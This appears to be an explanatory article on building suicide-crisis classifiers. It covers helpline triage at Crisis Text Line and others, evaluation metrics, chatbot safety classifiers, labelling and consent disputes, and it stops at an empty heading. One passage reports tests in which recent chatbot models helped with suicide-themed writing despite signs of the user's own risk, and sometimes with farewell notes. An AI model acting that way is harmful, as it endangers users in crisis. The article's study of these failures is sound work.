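# Training safety classifiers on the conversations of people in crisis

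## What a crisis classifier does and where its training conversations come from

A crisis classifier is a computer model that scores how likely a message or conversation is to show acute distress, such as suicidal intent. Text helplines use these models to decide whom a counsellor should answer first. Companies that run chatbots use them to decide when to show someone a helpline number or have an employee look at a conversation. To build a classifier, developers collect past texts, each of which a person or a procedure assigns to a category, called its label. They then adjust the model until its scores match the labels. The most realistic examples were written by people in crisis, which makes the training material very useful and very sensitive.

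### How a helpline turns words into a place in the queue

Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit whose volunteers counsel people by text message, has used software to sort its queue since it opened in 2013. Helplines do this because more people write than counsellors can answer. In 2020 the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline answered only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts, according to *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*. If a service answers messages in order of arrival, an urgent one can wait behind many less urgent ones.

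The first sorting program used a list of 50 words, including "die" and "suicide", that staff had chosen mostly by instinct. If one of these words appeared in someone's opening messages, the program marked the conversation as an imminent risk and moved it to the top. Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* reports that the program wrongly prioritized people who wrote things like "I'm not suicidal, just depressed" and missed people who described an attempt under way without using a listed word.

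So the list was replaced with a model that learned from the nonprofit's own records. The model took words and short phrases from the opening messages of past texters and measured how strongly each was associated with a counsellor later judging the texter to be at high risk. The measure, pointwise mutual information, is the logarithm of the ratio between how often the phrase and the judgement occurred together and how often they would have if they were unrelated. If a phrase appears in 1% of all conversations but 4% of the high-risk ones, the ratio is 4 and the phrase counts towards high risk. On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model produced 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and lowered the rate of missed cases by 13%.

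A later version combined several neural networks, which can take word order and context into account. Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* describes that system as it stood around the end of 2017, with 65 million messages to draw on. It read only the opening messages and identified 86% of the people at severe imminent risk, and the helpline could answer 94% of high-risk texters within five minutes. Crisis Text Line's current *Privacy Policy*, last updated in April 2026, is much vaguer and mentions only that automated processes may help set the order in which people reach a counsellor.

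Whatever model it uses, a crisis classifier turns text into a number, often between 0 and 1. Someone chooses a threshold, and the classifier flags any text that scores above it. The flag triggers an intervention, which may be a higher place in the queue, a helpline banner, a review by an employee, or a call to a relative or the police.

A lower threshold catches more people in danger and raises more false alarms. Swaminathan, a developer of the crisis-message classifier CMD-1, argues in a Medical Xpress article (2024) that the clinical teams who use the model should set the threshold, rather than its builders. This seems right, if only because the clinicians know how many flagged messages they can review in an hour.

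### Counting the errors

CMD-1 flagged 97% of high-risk messages and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. How many correct and false flags these rates produce depends on the base rate, the share of all messages that are actually high-risk. The table applies the rates to 10,000 messages and assumes, for illustration, that 100 of them (1%) come from people in crisis.

| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
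|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 97 | 297 | 394 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 9,603 | 9,606 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 97 out of 100. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 97 out of 394, or about 25%. About three out of four flags would be false alarms, even though the classifier gets 97% of each group right. The same classifier would have a precision of 78% at a base rate of 10%, and 3% at a base rate of 0.1%. In general, if *r* is the recall, *f* the share of other messages that the classifier wrongly flags, and *b* the base rate, then precision is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

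Developers often report accuracy instead, which is the share of all decisions that are right. Crisis Text Line reported 90.2% accuracy for its phrase-based model. Accuracy is a poor guide when true cases are rare, because a program that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate on the messages in the table. Recall alone can also mislead, since a program that flagged everyone would have perfect recall. Crisis Text Line reported 86% recall for its neural networks, a figure that would be more informative alongside their precision.

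Another common measure, the AUC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because it compares one case of each kind, it does not depend on the base rate, and a classifier with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms when true cases are rare.

These measures can differ widely for the same model. In *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies*, Badawi, Aitken and colleagues (2026) had a language model tag conversations from Kids Help Phone, a Canadian helpline for young people, with up to 39 issues, including suicide. They compared its tags with the issues that all three expert readers had ranked in their top two. Accuracy was 0.96 and the AUC 0.82, but recall was only 0.67 and precision was below 0.58.

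### Classifiers inside chatbots

Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, runs a suicide and self-harm classifier on its consumer site, Claude.ai. In a post from late 2025, Anthropic describes it as a small AI model that scans ongoing conversations. When the classifier flags a conversation, the user sees a banner offering a chat with a trained professional, a helpline to call, or resources for their country. The banner's listings come from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of verified helplines in more than 170 countries.

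The classifier looks for possible suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide), and it also flags fiction that centres on suicide or self-harm. Anthropic's published protocol also covers users who want advice on helping someone else. Under this definition, flagging a novelist's draft about suicide is correct, but a helpline sorting its queue would count the same flag as a mistake. The precision of the two systems would therefore not be comparable even if both organisations published it. The broad definition suits a mild intervention such as a banner, which a novelist can ignore, unlike a police visit.

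Anthropic doesn't give the classifier's recall or precision in either document, or describe the text used to train it. The post does say that Anthropic trains Claude itself on people's feedback about how it should act and on data the company generates. It also describes a test built on real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles, which users had shared through a feedback button. Anthropic had newer models continue conversations that an older model had begun, sometimes badly. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. These percentages measure how well the chatbot answers, not how many people in crisis the classifier catches.

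The investigations team at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, at first looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material rather than distress, Khaleej Times reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. By August 2025 the company had classifiers for self-harm content. OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that some harmful content had got through because the classifier underestimated its severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. It also wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken over a long exchange.

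People also spread what they reveal over several conversations. A request that looks ordinary on its own may mean something else if the same person wrote about wanting to die a week earlier. To deal with this, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier signs of risk, and ChatGPT uses them when a serious safety concern comes up later. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited but unspecified time, separate from ChatGPT's general memory.

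In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses about suicide and self-harm rose by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% across several conversations. OpenAI published no starting rates, so the first figure could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The tests used simulated high-risk conversations rather than conversations with real users at risk. The summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because an error in a summary can affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later conversation.

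OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a stronger response to some flags, in which the company may alert a friend or relative whom an adult user has named. When the automated system detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case, aiming to finish in under an hour, and decides whether to send a short notice that contains no chat text. Human review should filter out false alarms, but it adds delay. It also needs enough reviewers, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up.

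The related alerts for parents failed in outside tests of new accounts. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, and none triggered an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of history on sensitive topics. The Institute infers that the system responds more to accumulated history than to the severity of a message. If that is correct, the system is most likely to miss a teenager who opens an account in the middle of a crisis.

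OpenAI says that mental health experts helped it revise its policies and training, but it doesn't describe the conversations used to train its detectors in any of these posts. Crisis Text Line has disclosed more than either chatbot company. It trained its early model on opening messages, with labels from a survey that counsellors fill in after each conversation. It trained its neural networks on every conversation that counsellors had tagged "Suicide". This may be a mismatch, because the tag covers more than the imminent risk the networks were supposed to find.

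### Four kinds of training text

Helpline transcripts are the closest thing to a record of crises as they happen. Badawi and colleagues worked with 703,975 de-identified conversations (ones with names and other direct identifiers removed) that Kids Help Phone held from 2018 to 2023. Most are between 500 and 3,000 tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that language models process. Each conversation comes with timestamps, a rough location and one or more issue labels that the responder chose when it ended. The helpline keeps the data on its own infrastructure and does not release it to the public, which is partly why the team chose Llama 3, a model the helpline could run on its own machines.

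Crisis Text Line's archive is larger. For *Hanging in the Balance* (2025), a study of turning points in counselling, researchers had access to more than 1.5 million of its conversations from 2015 to 2020, after the nonprofit had redacted personal information. People now contact the service that many times a year, according to Crisis Text Line's *Annual Trends*, and the nonprofit keeps de-identified data indefinitely. These archives cover only the languages and countries of the services that built them. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) presents what its authors believe is the first suicide-risk classifier for helpline calls in Levantine Arabic.

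Chatbot logs are larger than any of these sources. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. But only the company that runs a chatbot can read its logs, and the relevant conversations are hard to find, which OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* attributes to their rarity. No counsellor has labelled them either. A developer has to search for examples with a keyword list or an earlier classifier, and the training set will lack any conversations the search misses.

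Most researchers have used neither source. *Applications of Large Language Models in the Field of Suicide Prevention* (Holmes, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, found 43 studies of language models and suicide or self-harm. Of these, 31 used social media posts, most often from Reddit (18 studies) or X (13), and only three used data from crisis counselling services. The review's search ended in February 2024, but researchers still use public posts. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to suicidal ideation, relies on two sets of about 1,500 posts and one of about 240, from sources that include Reddit and X. Researchers can use public posts when helplines, for good reasons, keep their transcripts private.

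Developers can also invent conversations. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, released more than 50,000 simulated chats, containing over a million messages, between AI models and users in crisis. It produced them to test chatbots, but a developer could train a classifier on similar text. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that, to help make the chats realistic, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned a week of their users' conversations and passed on anonymised patterns but not the conversations themselves. Simulation gives developers control they can't have with real data, since the same simulated user can talk to 77 versions of different models. However, the chats are less varied than their number suggests, because they involve only 157 simulated users.

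### Why the source matters

People write differently for different readers. Someone who texts a helpline has already decided to ask for help and knows that a trained person will reply. The counsellor asks about plans, means and timing, so the transcript often holds the facts that distinguish a passing thought from an emergency. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* points to another advantage of helpline contacts: a trained operator judges the risk during the conversation, while researchers who use posts or clinical notes have to infer it afterwards.

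A forum post is written for an audience, usually under a pseudonym, and no one has to ask the writer a follow-up question. Holmes and colleagues add that platforms suppress or delete posts about suicide and self-harm, so the most serious material may be the first to disappear from the training data. Ranking algorithms then promote posts that draw attention. The people who post may also differ from those the classifier will later assess.

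Chatbot users in distress may not ask for help. They may come for homework, a short story or practical advice, and their distress may emerge partway through or only by implication. Transluce found that recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide when the details suggested that the user's own life was at risk, and would sometimes help with farewell notes. A crisis classifier therefore has to recognise signs of danger in conversations about ordinary tasks.

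Helplines and chatbots also serve different mixes of people. Almost everyone who contacts a helpline is in some distress, and the helpline's classifier has to separate the most urgent cases from the rest. A chatbot's classifier has to pick out a few people in crisis from an enormous number who are planning holidays or fixing code. Helpline transcripts include very few conversations about such everyday tasks, and even fewer with crime writers. Training on real text therefore doesn't guarantee a good match, and the closest match for a chatbot company is its own logs.

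Still, there is a strong case for using real conversations rather than substitutes, and most of the evidence comes from the helplines' own experience. Crisis Text Line had to build its own language tools because ready-made ones, mostly based on formal writing, did not suit the way its texters wrote. At Kids Help Phone, a data analyst used keywords to search for conversations about bullying, and only 5 of 20 matches were relevant. A system that first had a language model describe each conversation in short phrases got 14 of 20 right. The sample is tiny, but like the experience with the 50-word list, it suggests that experienced people are not very good at guessing which words someone in trouble will use.

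What people write to crisis lines also changes over time. Kids Help Phone went from 19 issue labels to 39 partly because its responders had noticed new themes over the previous year, and the generated phrases still included subjects that the longer list lacked, such as immigration problems and the burden of caring for a relative. A classifier trained on an old archive will gradually fit current conversations less well, so its developers will keep wanting new ones.

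## How a conversation gets its label

The label on a training conversation may be a tag the volunteer picked, a clinical scale an operator filled in, or a supervisor's decision to send the police. A psychologist or a language model may also label the conversation long afterwards by reading the transcript. "High risk" can therefore mean very different things depending on who assigned the label and why.

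### The counsellor's own verdict

The labels that require the least extra work are the ones a helpline already collects, such as Kids Help Phone's issue tags. Badawi and colleagues describe choosing these tags as slow and difficult because the issues overlap. Like Crisis Text Line's "Suicide" tag, they indicate the subject of a conversation rather than the degree of danger, and the list has no separate tag for some problems, such as forced marriage.

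Counsellors at SafeUT, a crisis-text app with clients in Utah, Idaho and Nevada, also rate the danger after each conversation, as low risk, moderate risk, high risk or emergency referral. In *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk among text-based crisis counseling encounters*, Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023) used 5,992 of these conversations to train and test a neural network. They merged the three upper ratings into one "higher risk" class, 14.7% of the total, so a person at moderate risk got the same label as someone for whom a counsellor had called paramedics. On new conversations, the network had an AUC of 0.90, recall of 62% and precision of 60%.

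Four reviewers then re-read the 65 conversations that the network and the counsellor had labelled differently. In 32 of them the counsellor's label was higher risk and the network's was lower, and the reviewers judged the network's label correct in 15. In the other 33 the reverse was true. The paper's text implies that the reviewers judged the network correct in 20 of these, but its table gives 13, so they rejected the counsellor's label in either 28 or 35 of the 65 conversations. Nobody re-read the roughly 530 test conversations on which the network and the counsellor agreed, so the review doesn't show how many labels were wrong overall.

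Counsellors often handle several conversations at once and fill in the form while the next person waits. They may also know things that aren't in the transcript, such as someone's earlier contacts with the service. A label based on that knowledge can be correct even when a classifier can't learn it from the text.

### Questions nobody asked

A low-risk rating can mean that the person denied having suicidal thoughts, or that nobody raised the subject. *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers*, a survey of counsellors at a telephone emergency service, found that 26% never asked concretely about suicide, or asked only if the caller brought it up. That service didn't require counsellors to ask, but studies cited in the paper found that even at services that did, counsellors assessed the risk in only 50 to 60% of calls. Counsellors who held less stigmatising views of depression, or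 who felt well informed about suicide, asked more readily. So the label depends partly on which counsellor took the call, and some of the conversations a model learns from as low-risk will involve people in danger who were never asked about suicide.

The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, or C-SSRS, at least makes these gaps visible. Operators at Lebanon's national lifeline go through five of its items during the call, in order of severity:

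1. a wish to be dead;
2. active but non-specific thoughts of suicide;
3. thoughts that include a method;
4. some intention to act;
5. a specific plan, with the intention of carrying it out.

Each item is marked as present or absent. Separate codes show that the operator didn't ask, that the questionnaire's logic skipped the item, or that the caller didn't answer. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* reports that only 280 of 528 transcripts with unambiguous records had all five answers.

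The researchers counted a call as high risk if any of items 3 to 5 was present, even if other answers were missing. If the recorded answers were all no and at least one was missing, they dropped the call, because the missing answer could have been a yes. They dropped 16 calls for the high-risk label this way. Treating missing answers as noes would have kept more data, but it would also have trained the model to classify some people in danger as safe.

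As a side effect, the rule excluded 105 of the 438 calls with at least one answer from the high-risk data, because they had no answer to any of the three severe items. Many of those callers had probably denied active thoughts of suicide, so the questionnaire skipped the rest. If so, the training data came mostly from callers whom an operator already had reason to ask about methods and plans, and included few who were plainly safe. A complete set of answers does not guarantee a correct label either. The Lebanese paper cites a systematic review that found no questionnaire of this kind accurate enough to use on its own.

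### When the label is a rescue

Some researchers label a conversation by the action it led to. For *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning* (2025), Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues studied 3,309 suicide-related chats from 2019 to 2023 on Sahar, an Israeli service that offers anonymous support by online chat. They classed a chat as imminent risk if the volunteer and an on-call supervisor had decided during the chat to involve the police or the online child protection bureau. There were 312 imminent-risk chats, and the other 2,997 were classed as general risk.

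To check the labels, three clinical psychologists read 600 chats without knowing how the volunteers had classed them: 200 imminent, 200 general and 200 with no suicidal content. Their agreement with the volunteers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.731. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and *p*ₑ the share on which they would agree by chance, then

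κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With equal numbers in the volunteers' three categories, chance agreement is one third, and a kappa of 0.731 works out at agreement on about 82% of the chats.

That is respectable, but the study doesn't break down the other 18%. Chats with no suicidal content are presumably easy to recognise, so much of the disagreement may be between general and imminent risk, the distinction the model had to learn. The psychologists were also reading finished transcripts, so they could see whether a volunteer had written that help was on its way.

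The model counted phrases from 38 categories, such as loneliness, hopelessness and suicidal planning, and used logistic regression to give each category a weight. Its recall was 49.2%, so it missed about half of the chats that had led staff to call for outside help. Its precision was 46.7% and its AUC was 0.688.

### Rare cases and copied examples

Only 9.4% of the Sahar chats were imminent. Such a lopsided mix, called class imbalance, can produce a model that hardly ever predicts the rare category, because it makes few mistakes that way. Levi-Belz and colleagues oversampled the imminent chats, a common remedy in which developers repeat the rare examples in training. The opposite remedy, undersampling, discards some of the common examples.

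Correcting class imbalance may help less than its popularity suggests. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues predicted ovarian cancer in women with tumours, 20% of which were malignant. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 whether or not they corrected the imbalance. The corrections raised recall from about 30% to between 69% and 75%, but lowering the threshold without changing the data raised it by much the same amount. The corrections also made the predicted risks far too high.

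If developers repeated Sahar's imminent chats until they equalled the others in number, the classifier's odds of "imminent" would rise by a factor of 2,997/312, or about 9.6. A chat with a true 10% chance of being imminent would then get a score of about 52%. The order of the chats would stay the same, so this does no harm if staff use the scores only to sort a queue, but it would mislead a supervisor who read the 52% as the actual chance.

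Oversampling also raises a question about the 46.7% precision, since precision depends on the mix of cases in the test. Levi-Belz and colleagues describe repeating chats only during training, but they never state the test mix, and the published figures don't settle it. In a half-and-half mix, the model would have flagged 56% of the general-risk chats and only 49% of the imminent ones, which is hard to reconcile with an AUC well above chance. In the original mix, it would have wrongly flagged only about 6% of the general-risk chats, which would normally give an AUC of at least 0.72. A mix somewhere in between fits better, although averaging over several tests might also explain the mismatch.

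So the 46.7% is not a safe guide to how many flags would be right in practice. At the same threshold, precision across all of Sahar's chats could be no higher than in the original mix, because the study left out everyone who wasn't suicidal and some of those people would set off false alarms too.

### Learning what the staff do

Even a perfect score on the Sahar label would show only that a model can predict when Sahar's staff call for help. The strongest predictor was talk of a specific plan with the intention of carrying it out. Its odds ratio was 1.77, meaning that each step up in such talk multiplied the odds of "imminent" by 1.77. But under Sahar's procedure, volunteers typically also respond to such talk by contacting the supervisor, who may then contact the police. The paper acknowledges that the procedure may have inflated the predictor's strength. It adds that suicidal thoughts without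 a plan, which don't routinely trigger a rescue, also predicted the label, with an odds ratio of 1.30. This helps the paper's case somewhat, but a supervisor may well take such thoughts into account without a rule requiring it.

In the second study in *Text Psychometrics* (2026), Low, Mair and colleagues tried to predict which Crisis Text Line conversations would end in a request to the emergency services. Counsellors there ask about suicidal thoughts, plans, access to means and whether the person might act within 48 hours, in that order. If the risk seems high, a supervisor steps in, and may contact the emergency services if the texter is in immediate danger and can't make a safety plan or calm down. The label therefore depends partly on how well the counselling went. If two texters start out in equal danger and counselling calms only one of them, the other's conversation may be the only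 one labelled positive.

Low and colleagues compared the emergency cases only with people who had suicidal desires but no plan, means or timeframe. Someone who had a plan and then agreed to stay safe belongs to neither group, and so may be left out of the study. Leaving out these middle cases, which are the hardest to judge, makes the task easier than the one a supervisor faces.

The model's most useful predictors were, in order:

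1. mentions of lethal means;
2. mentions of other substance use and overdose;
3. how much the texter wrote compared with the counsellor;
4. mentions of police and incarceration;
5. the number of messages the counsellor sent.

Active suicidal thoughts and planning came only 18th, partly because everyone in the study was suicidal and the comparison group, by definition, had no means. The predictors involving the police and the counsellor's messages are more troubling. A counsellor preparing a rescue has to keep the texter writing, find out where they are and perhaps tell them that the police are coming. The texter may beg the counsellor not to send anyone. These exchanges add messages and the word "police" to the conversation after the staff have begun to act. A model can then do well by recognising a rescue in progress, without having learned much about who is in danger.

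This is an inference, because Low and colleagues don't test where the mentions of police come from, and some texters may have been in trouble with the law. There is also some evidence against it, since much of the signal comes early in the conversation. The area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, was already about 0.52 after the first 28 messages, compared with 0.62 for whole conversations. How good these scores are is unclear, because a model that guessed at random would score the base rate, and the paper gives two base rates. Emergency cases are 9% of the test set (206 of 2,358) in the text, but the chance line in the figure is at 0.22, so 0.62 is either about seven times chance or about three times.

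Hospital models seem to have a similar weakness. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* found that models trained only on clinician-initiated administrative data performed nearly as well as models trained on detailed medical records. If a doctor orders a test because a patient looks ill, the order predicts illness, so a model that relies on it can be accurate without giving the doctor any new information.

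The weakness matters most when a crisis classifier moves to a new setting. Low and colleagues suggest that, after validation, such models might work where there is no counsellor, for example on social media. In those settings there are no counsellor messages to count, and nobody has asked the questions that bring out plans and means. At the original helpline, the label stops being independent of the model once the model's flags prompt supervisors to step in.

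### Reading the transcript later

Researchers can avoid labels based on procedure by having experts read old transcripts. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) did this for *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings in automated suicide risk assessment*, using transcripts from krisenchat, a German chat service for people up to age 25. Four trained raters each read the complete counselling histories of 100 girls and women. They marked which of 16 risk factors were present, including hopelessness, suicide plans, widowhood and poverty, and the weighted total put each person in one of four risk levels.

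The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works with more than two raters. The raters agreed more on the low-risk level (0.91) than on the high-risk level (0.63). When they split two against two, the team counted the risk factor as absent, which makes the labels more likely to miss danger. The total also doesn't measure urgency, because a person can get points for old losses and past suicide attempts without being in danger at the time of the conversation.

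Labellers agree more easily when the question is narrower. For *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, staff labelled 171,468 snippets that 22 participants typed on their phones. They only had to decide whether each snippet contained suicide-related language, including jokes and exaggeration. Two people coded each snippet, with a kappa of 0.82, and a third settled disagreements. The labels are consistent, but a classifier trained on them would flag jokes about suicide as readily as actual plans.

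Later readers also can't ask follow-up questions, and many people never volunteer that they are thinking about suicide. Levi-Belz and colleagues cite an estimate that only 45.9% of people at risk disclose such thoughts.

Reading such texts for a living can be distressing. The best figures are for commercial content moderators. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. About a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Those who saw distressing material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. But these moderators also dealt with hate speech and child sexual abuse material, and a single survey can't show that the work caused the distress.

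There is less evidence on suicidal texts in particular. In *Barriers and Facilitators to User Engagement and Moderation for Web-Based Peer Support*, most of the moderators of young people's group chats said that talk of self-harm and suicidal thoughts could take an emotional toll, and one described worrying for days. *Understanding the Needs of Moderators in Online Mental Health Forums* warns that repeated exposure can also desensitise people. This could make the labels less accurate, since a desensitised annotator may rate the same message as less serious. A few projects try to catch the problem early. The instructions for a Russian dataset, described in *The methodology of Constructing the Large-Scale Dataset for Detecting Presuicidal and Anti-Suicidal Signals* (2026), point annotators to a test of emotional well-being and a standard depression questionnaire so that they can monitor their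 own state.

### Labels written by a language model

A language model is an attractive substitute because it can label an archive without anyone having to read it. Thomas and colleagues gave their 100 histories to Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that is now badly out of date, and had it rate every risk factor 30 times. Its repeated ratings agreed perfectly on who was at high or very high risk (an alpha of 1.00) when its instructions included no worked examples and the randomness was turned off. But with that setup it found only 5% of the high-risk cases and 6% of the very-high-risk ones, and it rated about half of all the people above low risk as low risk.

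Adding examples to the instructions raised recall to as much as 62% for high risk and 31% for very high risk. The model's reasoning could still be poor. In one case its output stated that the person had confirmed having a plan for suicide, then that they had expressed no current suicidal ideation. Newer models should do much better, but even for them a perfect alpha wouldn't show that the labels are correct, because a program can make the same mistakes every time.

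Developers who use a model also have to put their definition of a crisis in writing. The instructions in *CRADLE Bench* (2025), a test set of social media posts, define a crisis as immediate or serious harm that requires professional help, and exclude emotional distress alone. The model may give a post several labels and has to mark each as ongoing or past. One example combines past active suicidal ideation with ongoing passive ideation. By contrast, *Between Help and Harm* (2025) has the model choose a single category for the whole conversation and briefly explain its choice. Labeling the same archive under each set of instructions would therefore produce two different classifiers, even if the model followed both without error.

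*Between Help and Harm* checks the model's labels against those of human experts who follow the same instructions. This is a sensible test of whether the model applies the definition as people do, but it can't show whether the definition is good. The result also depends on how researchers combine the experts' answers. At Kids Help Phone, the language model's recall was 0.67 when a tag counted as correct only if all three experts had ranked it in their top two, but 0.40 when it counted if at least one expert had chosen it.

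## Consent in a crisis and the disputes at Crisis Text Line and Shout

A volunteer, a psychologist or a language model can label a conversation without anyone asking the person who wrote in for help. Using the text to train a classifier, or passing it to a university or a company, is secondary use, meaning use for a purpose other than the original one. Helplines have mostly relied on a link to their terms of service to cover such use. In early 2022, Crisis Text Line in the US and Shout in the UK had to defend that practice publicly within weeks of each other.

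### What consent requires

On the usual account, informed consent requires that people receive the relevant information, understand it, have the mental capacity to decide, and be free to refuse. A helpline that makes people accept its terms before they reach a counsellor has trouble meeting all four conditions.

The terms of service may tell texters how their conversations will be used, at least for research. *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships* (Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues, 2019) quotes the terms that Crisis Text Line used at the time, which disclosed a formal process for sharing conversations with researchers at universities and other institutions. But the same terms gave the organisation broad control of the data for any purpose, according to *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”* (2024) by Tim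 Reierson, a former Crisis Text Line volunteer who became its most persistent critic. Readers can learn very little about any particular use from a permission that broad.

It is harder to ensure that texters understand what they are agreeing to. In *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”*, Crisis Text Line's chief executive, Trujillo (2025), points out that every texter gets a link to the privacy policy, which now opens with a few bullet points in plain language. The bullet points help only texters who open the link. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, the technology scholar danah boyd (2022), a founding board member, writes that she knew no one would read the terms and advised everyone involved to proceed on that assumption. She cared more about training counsellors to explain the code word that deletes a texter's data, but they explained it only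 to texters who asked.

Distress doesn't automatically remove someone's capacity to decide, and many texters could surely make a sensible choice about their data. But nobody checks their capacity before sending the link. The people whose capacity is most doubtful, such as someone in the middle of a suicide attempt, also write the conversations most valuable for training a crisis classifier.

The practice's clearest failure is that texters aren't free to refuse the research. Trujillo writes that they must consent to the policy to use the service, so declining the research means giving up the counselling. Better wording can't fix this, because even a texter who understood every line would face the same choice.

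Doctors can treat an unconscious patient without consent because the treatment can't wait. Eysenbach (2025), in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, mentions urgent care as a setting where the usual form of consent may be impossible. This justifies counselling someone in crisis before discussing consent, but it doesn't obviously justify using the conversation to train a model, because training can wait.

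### The academic programme and its promise

In February 2016 Crisis Text Line invited academics to apply for access to its conversations. A data ethics committee of 15 members from 13 institutions helped write the rules and screened the proposals. More than 100 teams applied, and 20 were successful.

Pisani and colleagues describe strict controls. Each team needed approval from its university's institutional review board, a committee that vets research on people, and the university had to sign a data use agreement. Crisis Text Line removed names, addresses and similar details, and made other risky details, such as the name of a texter's university, less specific. Each team got only the variables it needed, on a remote machine with copying and exporting turned off. Staff checked manuscripts before submission for anything that might expose a texter or stigmatise a group. Projects could not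 target for-profit ventures or include plans to make money from the results.

Nearly all of these rules protect the data after the texter has shared it. Only one concerns the texter's own decision. Under it, organisations should tell users "in an unobtrusive way" that they share anonymised data with selected researchers. Crisis Text Line did this through the link to its terms. There is good reason not to interrupt someone who may be suicidal, but texters will miss a notice designed to be unobtrusive.

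The programme's public web page also made a promise. Its list of frequently asked questions ruled out selling the data or sharing it for commercial use, ending "Never ever ever." Reierson compared archived copies of the site and found that by 29 July 2017 the page redirected to one without the promise. Five days later Crisis Text Line told the committee that the programme would close at the end of September. Pisani and colleagues attribute the closure to the expense of hosting data, about $500 a month for one team, and to the staff time needed to help the researchers, which was far more than expected.

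### The licence to Loris.ai

The for-profit company Loris.ai was formed on 16 November 2017, less than four months after the promise disappeared. It made software to help companies handle conversations with their customers. On 10 January 2018 it received a licence to use Crisis Text Line's de-identified transcripts. Nancy Lublin, who cofounded Crisis Text Line, was chief executive of both organisations, and the nonprofit kept a significant share in the company.

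The board had reason to worry about money. Mashable's *Crisis Text Line tried to monetize its users* gives the helpline's 2017 income as $2.6 million, and boyd recalls that the board had already turned down insurers and other groups that wanted the data. Selling training based on what the helpline had learned seemed a better source of money. She voted for the company for a different reason, hoping that if more people learned a counsellor's skills, fewer would need a crisis line. She has since written that she would have voted against it had she known what she knows now.

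She described the agreement with Loris.ai as parallel to the one with researchers, since it gave the company controlled access to scrubbed data for a limited purpose. The security arrangements may have been similar, but the purposes can't have been, because the academic programme barred for-profit projects. If Loris.ai had applied as a research team, the ethics committee would have had to reject the application under its own rules, but Crisis Text Line apparently never consulted the committee's outside members about the licence.

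In November 2021 Reierson published a 13-page open letter to the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, which had printed the Pisani paper. He objected that a link to terms of service is not consent to research, that the paper barely dealt with children, and that it never mentioned Loris.ai. He also argued that volunteers are research subjects too, because they write about half of every conversation, and he could find no sign that they had agreed to this. That point was missing from most of the later debate.

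The letter attracted little notice until Politico reported on the arrangement on 28 January 2022. The next day Crisis Text Line defended itself by citing the Pisani paper. That weekend it also quoted the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group that had once called it a model steward of personal data. EPIC (2022) replied that its praise came from a 2018 letter on another matter. That letter was based on a discussion about sharing data with academics, without any technical review, and nobody had told EPIC about Loris.ai. The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022) called the helpline's defence "shakier" as a result.

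EPIC also argued that the arrangement extracted commercial value from people's most vulnerable moments. It said that even perfect de-identification could not put this right, and neither could any clause in the terms.

Crisis Text Line gave in on the evening of 31 January, three days after Politico's report. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, it announced the end of the sharing and a request that Loris.ai delete the data it had received. Trujillo later described the request more strongly, as a requirement to return or delete the data. The helpline did not confirm in either statement that the data were gone, or say what would happen to any models Loris.ai had trained on them.

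### The helpline's defence

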